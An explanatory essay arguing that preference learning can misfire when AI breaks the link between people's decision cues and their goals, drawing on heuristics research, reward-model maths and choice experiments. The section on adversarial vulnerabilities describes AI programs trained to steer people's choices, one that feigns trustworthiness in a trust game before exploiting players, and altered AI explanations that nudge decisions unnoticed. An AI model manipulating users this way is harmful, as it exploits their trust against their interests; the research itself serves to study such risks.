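# When AI changes the setting in which human preferences made sense

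## The argument and the ideas behind it

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to serve what people want. Nobody can write out in full what people want, so developers often have a system learn it from behaviour. They collect cases in which someone chose one option over another, train the system to predict such choices, and let it act on the predictions. This method, called preference learning, has a difficulty that comes more from how people choose than from computers.

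A shopper in a hurry chooses between two kettles by checking which has more reviews. This works as long as good kettles get more reviews than bad ones, which depends on the shop and its customers. If AI-written reviews flood the site, that may stop being true while her habit stays the same, and a system trained on years of her purchases has learned that habit. How much this should worry anyone depends on what makes such a habit good, which psychologists and economists have argued about for some seventy years.

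### Simon's scissors

The American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon doubted that people choose by working out every consequence of every option and picking the best, because they lack the time and information to do so. In 1956 he added that a creature's surroundings have properties that let it get by with simpler ways of choosing. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, treat this idea as the starting point of their field. In 1990 Simon compared what shapes rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the setting of the task as one blade and the mental powers of whoever is acting as the other. Both blades are needed, but Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, complained that most research on human inference had looked only at the mind.

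The other blade is the choice environment: the options a person faces, the signs she can judge them by, the payoffs, and the other agents involved. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, and his colleagues built a research programme called ecological rationality on the fit between the two blades. On this view, a way of choosing is rational to the degree that it achieves a person's goals in a given environment. *The Winds of Change* (Marewski and Hoffrage, 2021) describes rational behaviour in nearly those terms. So the same rule can be sensible in one environment and foolish in another, and nobody can judge it without saying where it will be used.

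The older standard is consistency. In standard economic theory, a person is rational if her preferences obey certain rules, whatever the setting. One rule is transitivity, which requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, list such context-free standards as the opposite of their own. The dispute between the two camps has been long and sometimes rude. From the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented systematic departures from the consistency rules and from probability theory, and many economists came to see rules of thumb mainly as a source of error. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, tell this history from Gigerenzer's side, but they grant that Kahneman and Tversky's famous 1974 article did not make the sweeping claims that came later.

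The argument about AI does not depend on which camp is right. It assumes only that the success of a rule of thumb depends on where someone uses it. But the contrast between the camps does show a problem for preference learning. The shopper who always buys the kettle with more reviews makes consistent, transitive choices both before and after the fake reviews arrive. Someone who looked only at the pattern of her choices, and never at the kettles, would find no sign that anything had gone wrong.

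### Cues, and a rule that uses one at a time

A heuristic is a simple rule for choosing or judging that ignores part of the available information. Most heuristics that matter here rely on a cue, an observable feature that stands in for something the person cannot observe directly. For example, the number of reviews a kettle has is a cue to how good it is.

Gigerenzer and his colleagues measure how good a cue is by its validity:

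v = right / (right + wrong)

The count covers only pairs of options that differ on the cue. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's standard example is the population of German cities. In 87% of the pairs where one city has a soccer team in the top league and the other doesn't, the city with the team is larger, so the cue has a validity of 0.87. Being the national capital has a validity of 1.00 in their data, but it separates only 2% of pairs, so a person who relied on it alone would have to guess most of the time.

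Their best-known heuristic, take-the-best, deals with this by going through the cues in order. Suppose someone has to say whether Munich or Heidelberg has more inhabitants. If she has heard of only one, she picks it. (In a pilot study with 26 Chicago undergraduates, the German cities the students recognised were larger than the ones they didn't in about 80% of comparisons.) If she has heard of neither, she guesses. If she knows both, she checks whether the cue she ranks as most valid separates them. Neither city is the national capital, so she moves to the next cue, whether a city once hosted a major exhibition. If she doesn't know, she moves to the third, whether a city has a soccer team. Munich has one and Heidelberg doesn't, so she answers Munich without considering the railway lines or the licence plates, and nothing she might have remembered about them could change her answer. If no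 cue had separated the cities, she would have guessed.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best by simulating people with different amounts of knowledge and having them compare all 3,403 possible pairs of Germany's 83 largest cities. Take-the-best matched or beat five methods that used all the available cues, including multiple regression, economists' usual tool for weighting evidence. Its best score was about 77% correct.

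Wang and colleagues explain precisely which features of the environment let people ignore evidence with so little loss. Suppose that the cues, in order of importance, deserve weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Each weight is larger than all the later ones added together, so the later cues can never outweigh an earlier one, and someone who skips them loses no accuracy. Two related conditions have the same effect. Özgür Şimşek looked for all three in 51 real data sets, and in the median data set at least one of them held for 90% of the comparisons. Small samples are a second reason. With little data, a regression that has to estimate many quantities picks up more accidents of the sample than a rule with less to estimate.

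Wang and colleagues add a caveat that limits how far any of this applies to human preferences. Researchers have studied take-the-best mostly for inferences, which have a right answer, such as which of two cities is larger. Whether vanilla is nicer than chocolate has no right answer, so a cue's validity can't be measured for that question. Real choices tend to mix the two, as when someone choosing a kettle considers both whether it will leak and whether blue suits the kitchen. An argument based on cue validity therefore applies only to the part of a choice in which the person is trying to find something out.

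### Rules that evolved and rules that people learned

"Adapted to the environment" can mean evolved or learned, and the literature doesn't consistently separate the two meanings. Gigerenzer and Goldstein mention male toads, which judge a rival's size in the dark by the pitch of its croak before deciding whether to fight. This tendency presumably evolved because deep croaks mostly came from large toads in the swamps where toads evolved. The soccer-team cue can't have evolved this way, because people picked it up from newspapers and television within their own lifetimes.

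Here, "familiar environment" means either the choice environment in which a person learned a heuristic or the ancestral one in which it evolved. When the environment changes, a person can drop a learned rule within weeks if she finds out that it has stopped working, but an evolved tendency may keep influencing her even after she knows. Claims about ancestral fit also deserve more doubt because they rest on reconstruction. Researchers can't count cue validities in the Pleistocene the way they could, with the right data, count how often review numbers pointed to the better kettle in 2015.

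Wang and colleagues say that research on how people acquire the learned kind has mainly examined individual trial and error, in which people come to favour strategies that have worked for them. They suspect that copying others is more common, but say that how it works remains to be investigated. If they are right, many people follow rules they have never seen work, and they may be slow to notice when those rules stop working.

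### What a system learns from choices

A common form of preference learning uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option gets a number, its score or reward, written r. The probability that a person picks A over B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

The probability that a person picks A depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is one half if the scores are equal, about 0.73 if A's score is higher by 1, and about 0.95 if it is higher by 3. In training, the developer starts with recorded choices and adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit those choices as closely as possible. If people pick A with probability P, the difference that fits is ln(P / (1 - P)).

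Chatbot developers use the method in two stages. First, human raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score answers to fit their comparisons. The developers then use those scores to train a second model, the one the public talks to. The formula does not include the raters' reasons at either stage. A rater who picked the better answer because she checked it and a rater who picked it because it was longer produce the same data.

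This example and its numbers are invented, and it is much simpler than any real shop. Shoppers choose between two products and can see only how many reviews each has. The product with more reviews is better in 80 of every 100 pairs, so the cue has a validity of 0.80. Shoppers follow the cue 95% of the time, and the other 5% are slips unrelated to quality. A developer fits a reward model to their choices with a single weight for "has more reviews", which comes out at ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9.

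Then AI-written reviews spread until the product with more reviews is the better one in only 50 of 100 pairs, the same as chance. The reward model has not changed, so its weight on this cue is still 2.9.

| In the invented example | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the product with more reviews is better | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Weight in the reward model | 2.9 | 2.9 |
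| Weight that would match the cue's validity | 1.4 | 0 |
| Pairs in which shoppers get the better product | 77 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Pairs in which an assistant that follows the reward model picks the better product | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

In the third row, a weight that matched the cue's validity would have been ln(0.80 / 0.20), about 1.4, even before the change. The reward model arrived at 2.9 because the weight measures how consistently shoppers follow the cue, not how often the cue is right. This mismatch did no harm before the change. An assistant that always recommended the higher-scoring product did slightly better than the shoppers, 80 against 77, because it followed their rule without their mistakes, so anyone who checked it then would have been pleased with it.

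The data in this example clearly point to the wrong conclusion, that shoppers want more reviews rather than better quality, so a cleverer learner would not avoid the mistake. A model that predicts people will buy whichever product has more reviews gets 95 of 100 choices right. A model that predicts they will buy the better product would get only 77 right, even with perfect information about quality. Training for accurate prediction therefore favours the first model.

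Retraining on fresh data captures only the adjustments people have already made. If shoppers still follow review counts out of habit, a reward model fitted to this month's purchases again gives review counts a weight of 2.9. If they have stopped relying on reviews and choose the product with more of them only half the time, the weight falls to zero, as it should. A real shop would also have returns, complaints and repeat purchases to learn from, and a model that used them could do better than this one.

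### Two forerunners

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, had already raised the general worry in 2018. He compared human values with machine-learning systems, which tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data and can fail badly on inputs an adversary has searched for. He saw no reason to think that human values are any more reliable. He suggested that even a well-intentioned AI system could give people so much power, or put them in such strange situations, that their moral development would lag behind and their value judgments would become more or less arbitrary. It could offer options that part of a person's motivation cannot resist, as some video games already do. By searching hard for what people most like, it could also in effect be searching for their weak points. Dai granted that new technology would cause some of these problems anyway, but he thought AI would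 make them worse by speeding up technology more than the wisdom to handle it.

Dai's claim goes further than the review example because it is about values themselves failing. Some who replied to him doubted that a person's values can be wrong by any standard except that person's own. The shopper in the review example wants a decent kettle both before and after the change, and only her way of finding one has failed. The claim about her is therefore smaller and much easier to test.

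Marewski and Hoffrage approach the subject from the psychology of heuristics. Their chapter is about abrupt, harmful change that affects most parts of life at once. They say they are playing devil's advocate against digital technology, which they believe also does much good. They use two invented lives as examples. Leaning-Bear, a Sioux born in 1860, grows up imitating the respected men around him, which means hunting, and stealing horses from other tribes. On the reservation, the same habit of imitation gets him punished for theft and leads him to drink. They write that continuing with old heuristics after such a change "can lead to disaster". Jenny, born in 1983, writes emails as if she were chatting with a friend, and in an imagined 2030 the authorities use decades of her stored messages against her. Although the chapter does not put it this way, she had relied on casual talk being forgotten.

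Both stories are illustrations and prove nothing. They add the mechanism to Dai's argument: a particular rule, the regularity it depended on, and the event that removed that regularity. Marewski and Hoffrage are concerned with how people and societies cope with such a change. A system trained on how Jenny wrote in 2005 raises a further problem, since it could keep serving her old habit after she had decided against it.

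### The argument, premise by premise

Together, these ideas form an argument with six premises. In the last premise, "alignment target" means whatever an AI system is supposed to serve.

1. People often choose by a cue, because they cannot observe the thing they are after or have no time to check it. (Empirical.)
2. A heuristic of this kind achieves a person's goal only as far as the cue goes together with the thing she is after, in the environment where she uses it. (Empirical, though close to true by definition.)
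3. AI can weaken or break that link, and can do so before people change how they choose. (Empirical.)
4. A system trained on choices from the familiar environment learns to favour what the cue favours, and goes on favouring it after the link has broken. (Empirical.)
5. The person has a goal that is distinct from the heuristic, and she still has it when her choices no longer achieve it. (Philosophical.)
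6. Where the heuristic and the goal come apart, the alignment target is the goal. (Philosophical.)

The conclusion is that when AI breaks the link between a cue and a goal, a system trained on people's past choices will satisfy the heuristic rather than the goal, and so will miss its alignment target.

The first two premises are fairly well supported. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that recognition alone predicted between 90% and 100% of individual choices in one set of experiments, even after the experimenters had taught people facts that favored the opposite choice. A philosopher would challenge the fifth and sixth premises. Someone who thinks a preference is nothing more than a disposition to choose will reject the fifth and say that the assistant in the review example did nothing wrong, because shoppers chose the product with more reviews and got it.

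The fourth premise is true of the toy reward model by construction, but it may not be true of a large model trained on many kinds of evidence. Plaut argues more broadly in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that AI systems in general settings are bound to meet situations unlike their training, and that no reward function, whether designed or learned in advance, can be correct for all of them. This supports the premise but doesn't prove it, because a reward function that fails in some situations can still handle a flood of fake reviews quite well, for instance if its training data included what buyers said about the kettle six months later.

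The argument depends most on the third premise, which claims, among other things, that AI did the damage. People were faking reviews long before language models could write them, so a cue may already have been in decline, and only measurements from before and after can show what AI added. It also matters whether the person using a cue faces an opponent. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has objected to the whole heuristics programme that "catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another". A seller who buys fake reviews is closer to the liar, although Hertwig and colleagues point to simulations in which some simple rules hold up well against opponents.

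The second claim is that people are slow to adjust. If shoppers gave up on review counts within a week, systems trained on their choices could soon catch up and the problem would be brief. But if the kettle takes a year to fail, or the buyer never learns that the other one was better, she has little to learn from and may keep relying on review counts for a long time. Experimenters can measure how quickly people drop a rule that has stopped working, most cleanly in games where they set the payoffs and can change them partway through.

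## Laboratory games in which the payoffs change

Psychologists have used a simulated stock market to measure how people abandon a decision rule that has stopped working well. In each round, the player sees two or three fictional companies and picks the one whose shares she thinks will do best. Each company has a few yes-or-no cues, such as whether its turnover has grown in recent months, but she has to click on a cue to see it, usually for a fee. She then finds out what her choice earned and moves on to the next set of companies, often for more than a hundred rounds. The experimenters record which cues she looked at and infer from her choices how she used them.

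A shopper might want many things from a kettle, but a player's goal in the game is to earn as much as possible, and the experimenters know what each way of choosing would earn on average. They can therefore tell when her strategy has stopped serving her goal, which is harder to do in real shopping.

### When a second cue is worth its price

Ben Newell and two colleagues ran a version with 24 players in 2003, which Rieskamp (2008) later reanalysed in *The importance of learning when making inferences*. Players could buy up to six cues, which cost a penny each, and earned 7 pence for a correct answer. A player who guessed without buying cues would average 3.5 pence a round, while one who bought all six would make at most a penny.

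The best cue was right 90% of the time when it separated the two companies, so a player who bought only that cue and followed it would average 5.3 pence in those rounds (90% of 7, minus 1). A second cue would cost another penny, and even perfect accuracy would add only 0.7 pence to her winnings, so she should stop after the first cue, as take-the-best does.

Under other payoffs, a player should keep buying cues because the extra accuracy earns more than the clicks cost. If the cues matter about equally, for example, a company that fails on the first cue may pass on the next three and be the better buy, and a player who stopped at the first cue would miss it. Researchers call this kind of market compensatory, because later cues can make up for an earlier one, and the opposite kind noncompensatory, but "many-cue market" and "one-cue market" are easier to keep apart.

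People who come to the game fresh are fairly good at working out which market they are in. In an early experiment by Arndt Bröder, the choices of about 65% of players fitted take-the-best when information was expensive. That might only have shown that people dislike paying, so he and his colleagues then kept the price of a cue the same and varied what the choices earned. Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, put together 11 such conditions. The better take-the-best paid compared with weighing all the cues, the more players used it, with a correlation of 0.83 across the conditions. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together in a perfectly straight line.)

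That correlation describes groups, and in every condition a significant share of individual players used the less profitable strategy. In another experiment, 38% kept buying a useless cue. Bröder and Newell report that 15 plausible personality traits did not explain who preferred which strategy. They suspect that players feel safer with all the information in front of them and have to learn that they can ignore some of it.

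### Players who had learned the other market

In *Adaptive flexibility and maladaptive routines in selecting fast and frugal decision strategies*, Bröder and Schiffer (2006) tested people who had already adapted to one market. According to Rieskamp, 120 people in the first experiment each made 160 choices among three companies. Each company had four cues, and each cue a player bought cut the player's gain by 4%, so buying all twelve cut it by 48%. Some players started in a one-cue market and the others in a many-cue market. After 80 choices, half of the players moved to the other market, and half of those who moved got a hint that something had changed.

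Most players who moved kept the strategy they had used in the first half. Bröder and Newell report that the hint and a similar but different task each made only a marginal difference.

Rieskamp reanalyzed the data, sorting the players by whether take-the-best or a weighted sum of all the cues better predicted their choices. His results for the second half of the experiment show how much a player's history mattered.

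| Choices 81 to 160 | Players in this market from the start | Players who came from the other market |
|---|---|---|
| One-cue market: share using take-the-best | 77% | 65% |
| Many-cue market: share weighing all the cues | 70% | 27% |

The 27% is even less impressive than it looks. In the first half, about 21% of the players in the one-cue market were already weighing cues, so 80 rounds in a market that rewarded weighing seem to have won over very few of the others. The 65% needs a similar discount, because about 42% of players in the many-cue market had used take-the-best all along. (These comparisons are rough, since the first-half figures include people who never changed markets.)

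Bröder and Schiffer analyzed the same choices and got different results. They allowed for several versions of cue-weighing where Rieskamp allowed for one, so they classified more players as weighing cues, and they found no switch to take-the-best among players who arrived in the one-cue market. Bröder and Newell say that cue-weighers were somewhat more likely to keep their strategy than users of take-the-best, the reverse of what Rieskamp's figures suggest. Rieskamp leaves open which classification is right. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that many people stick with an old strategy, but its evidence about which strategy is harder to leave is weak.

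Any attempt to infer what people want from what they choose has the same problem, because the result depends partly on which explanations the analyst allowed for in advance. Here, two careful analyses of the same data disagreed even though everyone knew what the players were trying to do.

Some players may also have stuck with one cue, even when using many would have earned them more, because they thought the extra earnings weren't worth the work. But that can't explain why anyone would go on buying cues she no longer needed.

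### Why a successful strategy is hard to leave

Rieskamp explains the inertia with a theory called strategy selection learning, which he had developed with a colleague. Each strategy that a player might use has a running total, written q, and the probability that she uses strategy i is its share of all the totals:

p(i) = q(i) / (q(1) + q(2) + ...)

The totals start at levels that reflect her past experience with similar problems. After each choice, her earnings go into the total for the strategy she used, and the other totals don't change. A strategy that pays well therefore gets a larger share, so she uses it more and its total grows even faster.

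Suppose a player has built up 900 points for take-the-best and 100 for weighing the cues, so she uses take-the-best nine times out of ten. Then the market changes, and take-the-best earns 5 points a round while weighing the cues earns 10. Over the next ten rounds she uses take-the-best nine times, which adds 45 points, and weighs the cues once, which adds 10. The totals are now 945 and 110, and the probability that she uses take-the-best has fallen from 90% to 89.6%.

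She switches slowly because her old successes still count in full and because she rarely tries the alternative, so she has little chance to see that it pays twice as much. If take-the-best had started to lose her money, its total would have shrunk and she would have switched sooner. A shopper misled by fake reviews would also switch slowly, because even a mediocre kettle boils water and so still gives her some benefit.

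Real players adapted faster than the theory predicts. In Rieskamp's simulation of further rounds, players who had moved into the many-cue market needed about 100 more rounds after the experiment ended before weighing the cues became their more likely choice. He also tried a version in which old earnings faded by about 7% a round, which matched the observed decline better. But after a penalty for the added complexity, the simpler version did better for 90 of the 120 players. Both versions assigned an average probability of only 0.58 to the option a player chose, compared with 0.33 for guessing among three companies. So the theory explains the general pattern but leaves a lot of individual behaviour unexplained.

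Bröder and Schiffer instead thought that people work out the payoffs when a task is new, settle on a strategy, and then apply it by routine without checking. Rieskamp replies that nobody has specified when people switch modes. He also points out that players who stayed in the many-cue market gradually learned to weigh the cues during the first 80 choices, which isn't what one would expect if they had worked out the payoffs at the start.

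The two explanations imply different remedies. If people are choosing without thinking, a conspicuous warning might get them to reconsider. If they learn from running totals, they have to try the alternative and get better payoffs from it. The weak effect of the hint fits Rieskamp's explanation somewhat better, although people were told only that something had changed, not what to do about it.

*Has the World Changed?*, a report on an experiment with four decks of cards, points out that sticking with a routine saves effort and protects people from overreacting when results fluctuate. A player who dropped her strategy after every bad round would do badly in a stable market. But a real change can look like a run of bad luck for quite a while.

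Two online experiments published in 2024 examined when people try something else even though their current choice still works. Across the two, 299 adults chose repeatedly among four jars of water to put out a simulated forest fire. Players picked the best jar about 95% of the time when the jars' yields were stable, but only a little over 40% of the time when the yields kept changing. Picking at random would have been right 25% of the time.

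The experimenters also made some rounds harsher by having the player's tank leak, so that a poor choice did more damage. When yields were changing, players in the harsh rounds seemed to leave a good jar slightly less often, but the effect was so small that it may not be real. The difference between the two experiments was clearer. Players in the second earned 3 pence for every full tank on top of their fee, and when yields were changing they left good jars less often than players in the first, who got only a fee. The two groups were recruited at different times, not randomly assigned, so this comparison is weaker evidence. If the effect is real, people with more to lose explore less and will be slower to find out that a better option has appeared.

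### A program that sets the payoffs to steer the player

In the stock-market games, the experimenters fixed the payoffs in advance. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, instead had an AI program arrange the game to steer people. They first trained a small neural network to predict a player's next move from her earlier moves and their results, using records of people playing an ordinary version of the game. They then trained a second program, by trial and error, to steer this simulated player, because training it on real people would have taken far too long. Finally, they tested the second program on new volunteers online.

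In the simplest game, the player repeatedly chose the left or the right square and saw either a smiley face, worth a cent, or a sad one. The program's task was to get the player to prefer one of the squares, the target. Before each choice, it set whether each square would pay, but it had to put exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole game, so it couldn't just put more on the target. The 157 players still chose the target in 70% of rounds on average. The researchers compared this with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards, not with a control group given random rewards.

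The program did this by timing the rewards. In simulated games, it put rewards on the left square when the player was likely to choose left, and used up the rewards on the right square when the player was unlikely to choose right. Some simulated players tended to go back to the left after an unrewarded try on the right, and the program placed a reward on the right at that moment, when they would miss it.

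The human players chose reasonably. Staying with the square that has been producing rewards is a good rule as long as the rewards don't depend on what the player is about to do, but the program made them depend on it. To do so, it needed an accurate model of people in particular. A version trained against a standard learning algorithm got the simulated human players to choose the target only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the version trained on human data.

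Dezfouli and colleagues also used a ten-round trust game. In each round the human player receives 20 units and can send any part of them to the program. The experimenters triple whatever she sends, and the program decides how much to return. People generally sent more after a generous repayment, so repayments worked as a cue to whether the partner could be trusted.

A program trained to earn as much as possible repaid well in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 players than a partner that made random repayments did from 232 others. The program had learned to make the early repayments that people took as a sign of trustworthiness, without being trustworthy. The researchers also trained a version to make the two sides' earnings as equal as possible. With 155 players, it left a smaller earnings gap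 than either the first program or the random partner, which shows that the same method can also be used to benefit players.

The smallest effect came in a test of attention, in which people press a key when they see a common symbol and hold back when they see a rare one. The program controlled only the timing of the rare symbols. Players made an average of 11.7 errors over 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This comparison did use two groups of people, but it measures lapses of attention more than choice.

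The networks that modelled the players were tiny, with at most ten units, so these results don't show how far a stronger system could steer people. A company with records of millions of customers could presumably build a much better model of them. But the program in the game with the squares controlled everything a player gained or lost, and few companies have that much control over their customers.

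Other researchers have since applied a similar approach to the explanations AI systems give for their recommendations. They modelled how people combine a recommendation with its explanation, then altered the explanations to push people towards particular decisions. People's decisions shifted as intended, and they often noticed nothing wrong with the explanations.

### From the games to real choices

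The stock-market experiments didn't involve AI, so they are evidence about how slowly people adjust, not about whether AI causes the harm. Among players who moved from the one-cue to the many-cue market, take-the-best still predicted choices better than cue-weighing throughout the second half. A reward model retrained on the latest rounds would therefore still have learned the old rule, even at the end of the experiment.

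People may adjust more slowly outside the laboratory. A player learns within seconds what her choice earned and can try again immediately, but a kettle buyer can do neither. The buyer may also have trusted review counts for a decade, and in Rieskamp's theory, a long record of success makes a strategy harder to abandon. Rieskamp also suggests that even 80 rounds may be too few for people to adapt, and kettle buyers get far fewer chances than that.

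Other features of the games make people look more stubborn than they are. Dezfouli and colleagues paid 40 cents for taking part plus a cent for each smiley face or unit earned, which gave players little reason to rethink their habits. The players also couldn't learn from friends or the news that the payoffs had changed, and they had only a short session to notice it themselves. An employer who keeps hiring the wrong people has far more reason to look for a better cue and has months to find one.

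Most of the people in the online games were also volunteers doing small tasks for pay, and people elsewhere may be more or less willing to switch. In earlier puzzle experiments, only about one in ten Americans switched from a solution they had learned to a better one, while Himba pastoralists in Namibia were about four times as likely as American adults to find and use the better one.

The stock-market games also do not measure tastes, such as how much risk a player would take for a larger sum or how long she would wait for it. She only has to find out which shares earn the most.

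## Measured attitudes to risk and delay

Some people will accept a coin toss that pays $15 on heads and costs $10 on tails, while others will refuse. Some would rather have £100 today than £150 in two years, while others would wait. Economists usually treat these differences as tastes and estimate them from people's choices, using formulas much like the one behind reward models. A developer building an assistant to look after someone's savings could do the same.

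The assistant can keep using such an estimate for years if it describes the person. But part of it may reflect the amounts she had recently seen, or how often people around her broke their promises, and both can change.

### Judging an amount by its rank

In the standard theory, each person has a utility function, a curve that converts money into what it is worth to her. The curve usually starts steep and then flattens, so going from £100 to £200 adds more than going from £900 to £1,000. Similar curves convert probabilities and delays into weights. Theorists generally assume that a person's curves stay the same when the options change.

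In 2006 Neil Stewart, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, and two colleagues proposed a theory that does without the curves, called decision by sampling. A person compares an amount with a few other amounts in her memory and counts how many of them it beats. Stewart, Reimers and Harris (2015), in *On the Origin of Utility, Weighting, and Discounting Functions*, write the value of an amount x as

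s(x) = (number of amounts in the sample that x beats) / (number of amounts in the sample)

Ten dollars beats three of the four amounts in a sample of $2, $5, $8 and $15, so its value is 3/4. In a sample of $2, $15, $19 and $25, it beats only one, so its value drops to 1/4. For losses and delays, smaller numbers beat larger ones.

The familiar curves then follow from what people encounter in daily life. Bank accounts receive many small credits and few large ones, so raising a prize from £100 to £200 moves it past more remembered sums than raising it from £900 to £1,000 does. Stewart and colleagues derive the usual curve for probabilities in the same way, because everyday English mentions very high and very low chances more often than middling ones.

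Judging by rank is a heuristic, because it ignores the size of the gaps between amounts. It should work well enough when the amounts a person remembers resemble the offers open to her now. A job seeker who has seen twenty salaries for similar work can tell a good offer by where it falls among them. If she has spent the morning reading about footballers' pay, judging by rank may mislead her.

### Experiments that changed the curves

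If the theory is right, changing the amounts a person sees should change their utility function. In their first experiment, Stewart and colleagues had 41 students choose between gambles, such as a 60% chance of £200 or a certain £10. One group saw the amounts £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500. The other saw £10, £310, £410, £460, £490 and £500. Both lists ranged from £10 to £500, but most of the amounts were small in the first and large in the second. The students knew that the experimenters would play out two of their choices for real money, scaled down to at most £5.

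The group with mostly small sums produced the usual curve, which flattens as the sums grow, but the curve for the group with mostly large sums grew steeper. With £500 counting as 1 for both groups, the small-sums group valued £200 more highly than the large-sums group valued £310. £200 was the second-largest amount in the small-sums list, and £310 was the second-smallest in the large-sums list. The experimenters assigned students to the groups at random, so differences in taste are unlikely to explain the result. Two follow-ups gave similar results, although in the online one the difference in the curves' overall shape fell just short of statistical significance.

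Another experiment did the same for delays. Thirty students chose between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later. Some saw delays bunched at the short end (a day, two days, a week, up to a year), and others saw delays spread evenly over the year. Two months is one of the longer delays in the bunched list but one of the shorter ones in the even list. Students who saw the bunched list discounted money two or six months away more heavily than the others did.

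Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory too. In an earlier study that Stewart and colleagues describe, shoppers leaving a supermarket chose between a small chance of £1.50 and a larger chance of 50p. Those who had mostly bought things priced between the two sums tended to choose the £1.50, as if the gap between the prizes had grown, although the prices had nothing to do with the lottery. (A similar experiment, in which people thought about their birthday before choosing between delays, failed in at least one replication.) Employees also put more of their pension into shares when their employer offered more share funds, although they could have chosen any mix of shares and bonds either way. Stewart and colleagues note that a habit of spreading money equally over the available funds would also explain this.

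An assistant that picks which funds or products to display is in the same position as the employer. Its selection could change how much risk a person appears to want, and the assistant could then infer from her choices that she wants that much risk.

Stewart and colleagues leave open whether an underlying stable curve exists. If it does, they argue, it must be quite malleable, because changing the list of amounts or delays shifted the curves about as much as they differ between people. Stewart later co-wrote *Reexamining How Utility and Weighting Functions Get Their Shapes* (2019), which offers a new interpretation of the results, so rank may not be the whole explanation.

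### Can loss aversion disappear?

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. It is central to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. Many researchers regard it as a stable trait and express its strength as a number, λ (lambda). On a coin flip that could lose $10, a person with a λ of 2 needs a possible gain of $20 to make up for the possible loss. Someone with a λ of 1 gives gains and losses equal weight.

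Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, noticed that an earlier study had offered gains of up to $40 but losses of up to $20. A $20 gain and a $10 loss are each half the largest amount offered. If people judge amounts by their rank among those offered, the two should feel equally big, which gives a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2, close to the median of 1.93 that the study found.

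So they varied the ranges. People accepted or rejected a series of 50/50 gambles, and the researchers fitted each person's answers with

ln(P / (1 - P)) = b + g × gain + l × loss

where P is the probability of accepting and b is any general readiness to say yes. They took λ as the size of l divided by g. Two online experiments used hypothetical money, with 323 and 382 people left after exclusions. In the laboratory, 82 people had £6 in hand and could win or lose a tenth of the amounts in one gamble if they had accepted it.

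| Largest gain and largest loss | Median λ, online | Median λ, online repeat | Median λ, laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 and $20 | 1.79 | 1.59 | 1.81 |
| $20 and $20 | 1.00 | 1.01 | not run |
| $40 and $40 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| $20 and $40 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Loss aversion was strong only when gains had a wider range than losses. With equal ranges, it vanished online and was weak in the laboratory. The evidence for the reversal in the last row is weaker, because the confidence interval reached 1.00 in two of the three experiments. In a further experiment with losses of up to $60 and gains of up to $20, λ was 1.01, although Walasek and Stewart had predicted a clear reversal.

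Given these results, an assistant could learn a λ of 1.79 or 1.02 depending on the questionnaire. If it were offered the coin toss that pays $15 or costs $10, an assistant with a λ of 1.79 would weigh the loss as $17.90, more than the $15 gain, and turn the toss down. With a λ of 1.02 it would accept, and over many tosses its owner would gain an average of $2.50 per toss.

In *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart* (2021), Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected that each condition had used different gambles. The formula could therefore give different values of λ even if nobody's attitude to losses had changed.

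Suppose, for example, that someone values every sum, won or lost, at its square root. She weighs gains and losses equally, and a sum's rank doesn't affect how she values it. The formula assumes straight lines, and a straight line fitted to a square-root curve is flatter over sums up to $40 than over sums up to $20, by a factor of about 1.4. When gains run up to $40 and losses up to $20, the line for her gains is therefore flatter than the line for her losses, and λ comes out at around 1.4. Swapping the ranges gives about 0.7, and equal ranges give 1. These estimates follow the pattern in the table, in a milder form, even though she has no loss aversion. When André and de Langhe compared only the gambles that every condition shared, the differences in λ disappeared.

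Walasek and Stewart, now with Timothy Mullett, conceded the point about λ in *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*. But they also counted how often people accepted the shared gambles, which requires no formula, and found very large differences. People who had been seeing gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20 were less likely to accept a chance to win or lose $10 than people who had been seeing gains of up to $20 and losses of up to $40.

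They then extended the objection to estimating λ in general. Using a large set of risky choices from another study, they estimated each person's λ once from a random half of the choices and once from the other half. People with a middling λ in one half could rank among the most or the least loss-averse in the other. They concluded that estimating λ from such choices is futile. The warning applies to any comparison of fitted values across different sets of choices, including Stewart's own curves for £200 and £310.

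André and De Langhe (2021) answered that researchers should test a theory on data that only that theory predicts. That demand is fair here, because a simple habit could also explain people's choices on the shared gambles. A reviewer of the original article had suggested that people may accept about half of the gambles they are offered. Someone who accepts the better half will refuse a middling gamble among good ones and take it among bad ones, without comparing gains with other gains or losses with other losses. Under either explanation, a person's answer depends on the other gambles in the set, so the evidence that acceptance depends on the environment is stronger than the evidence for decision by sampling.

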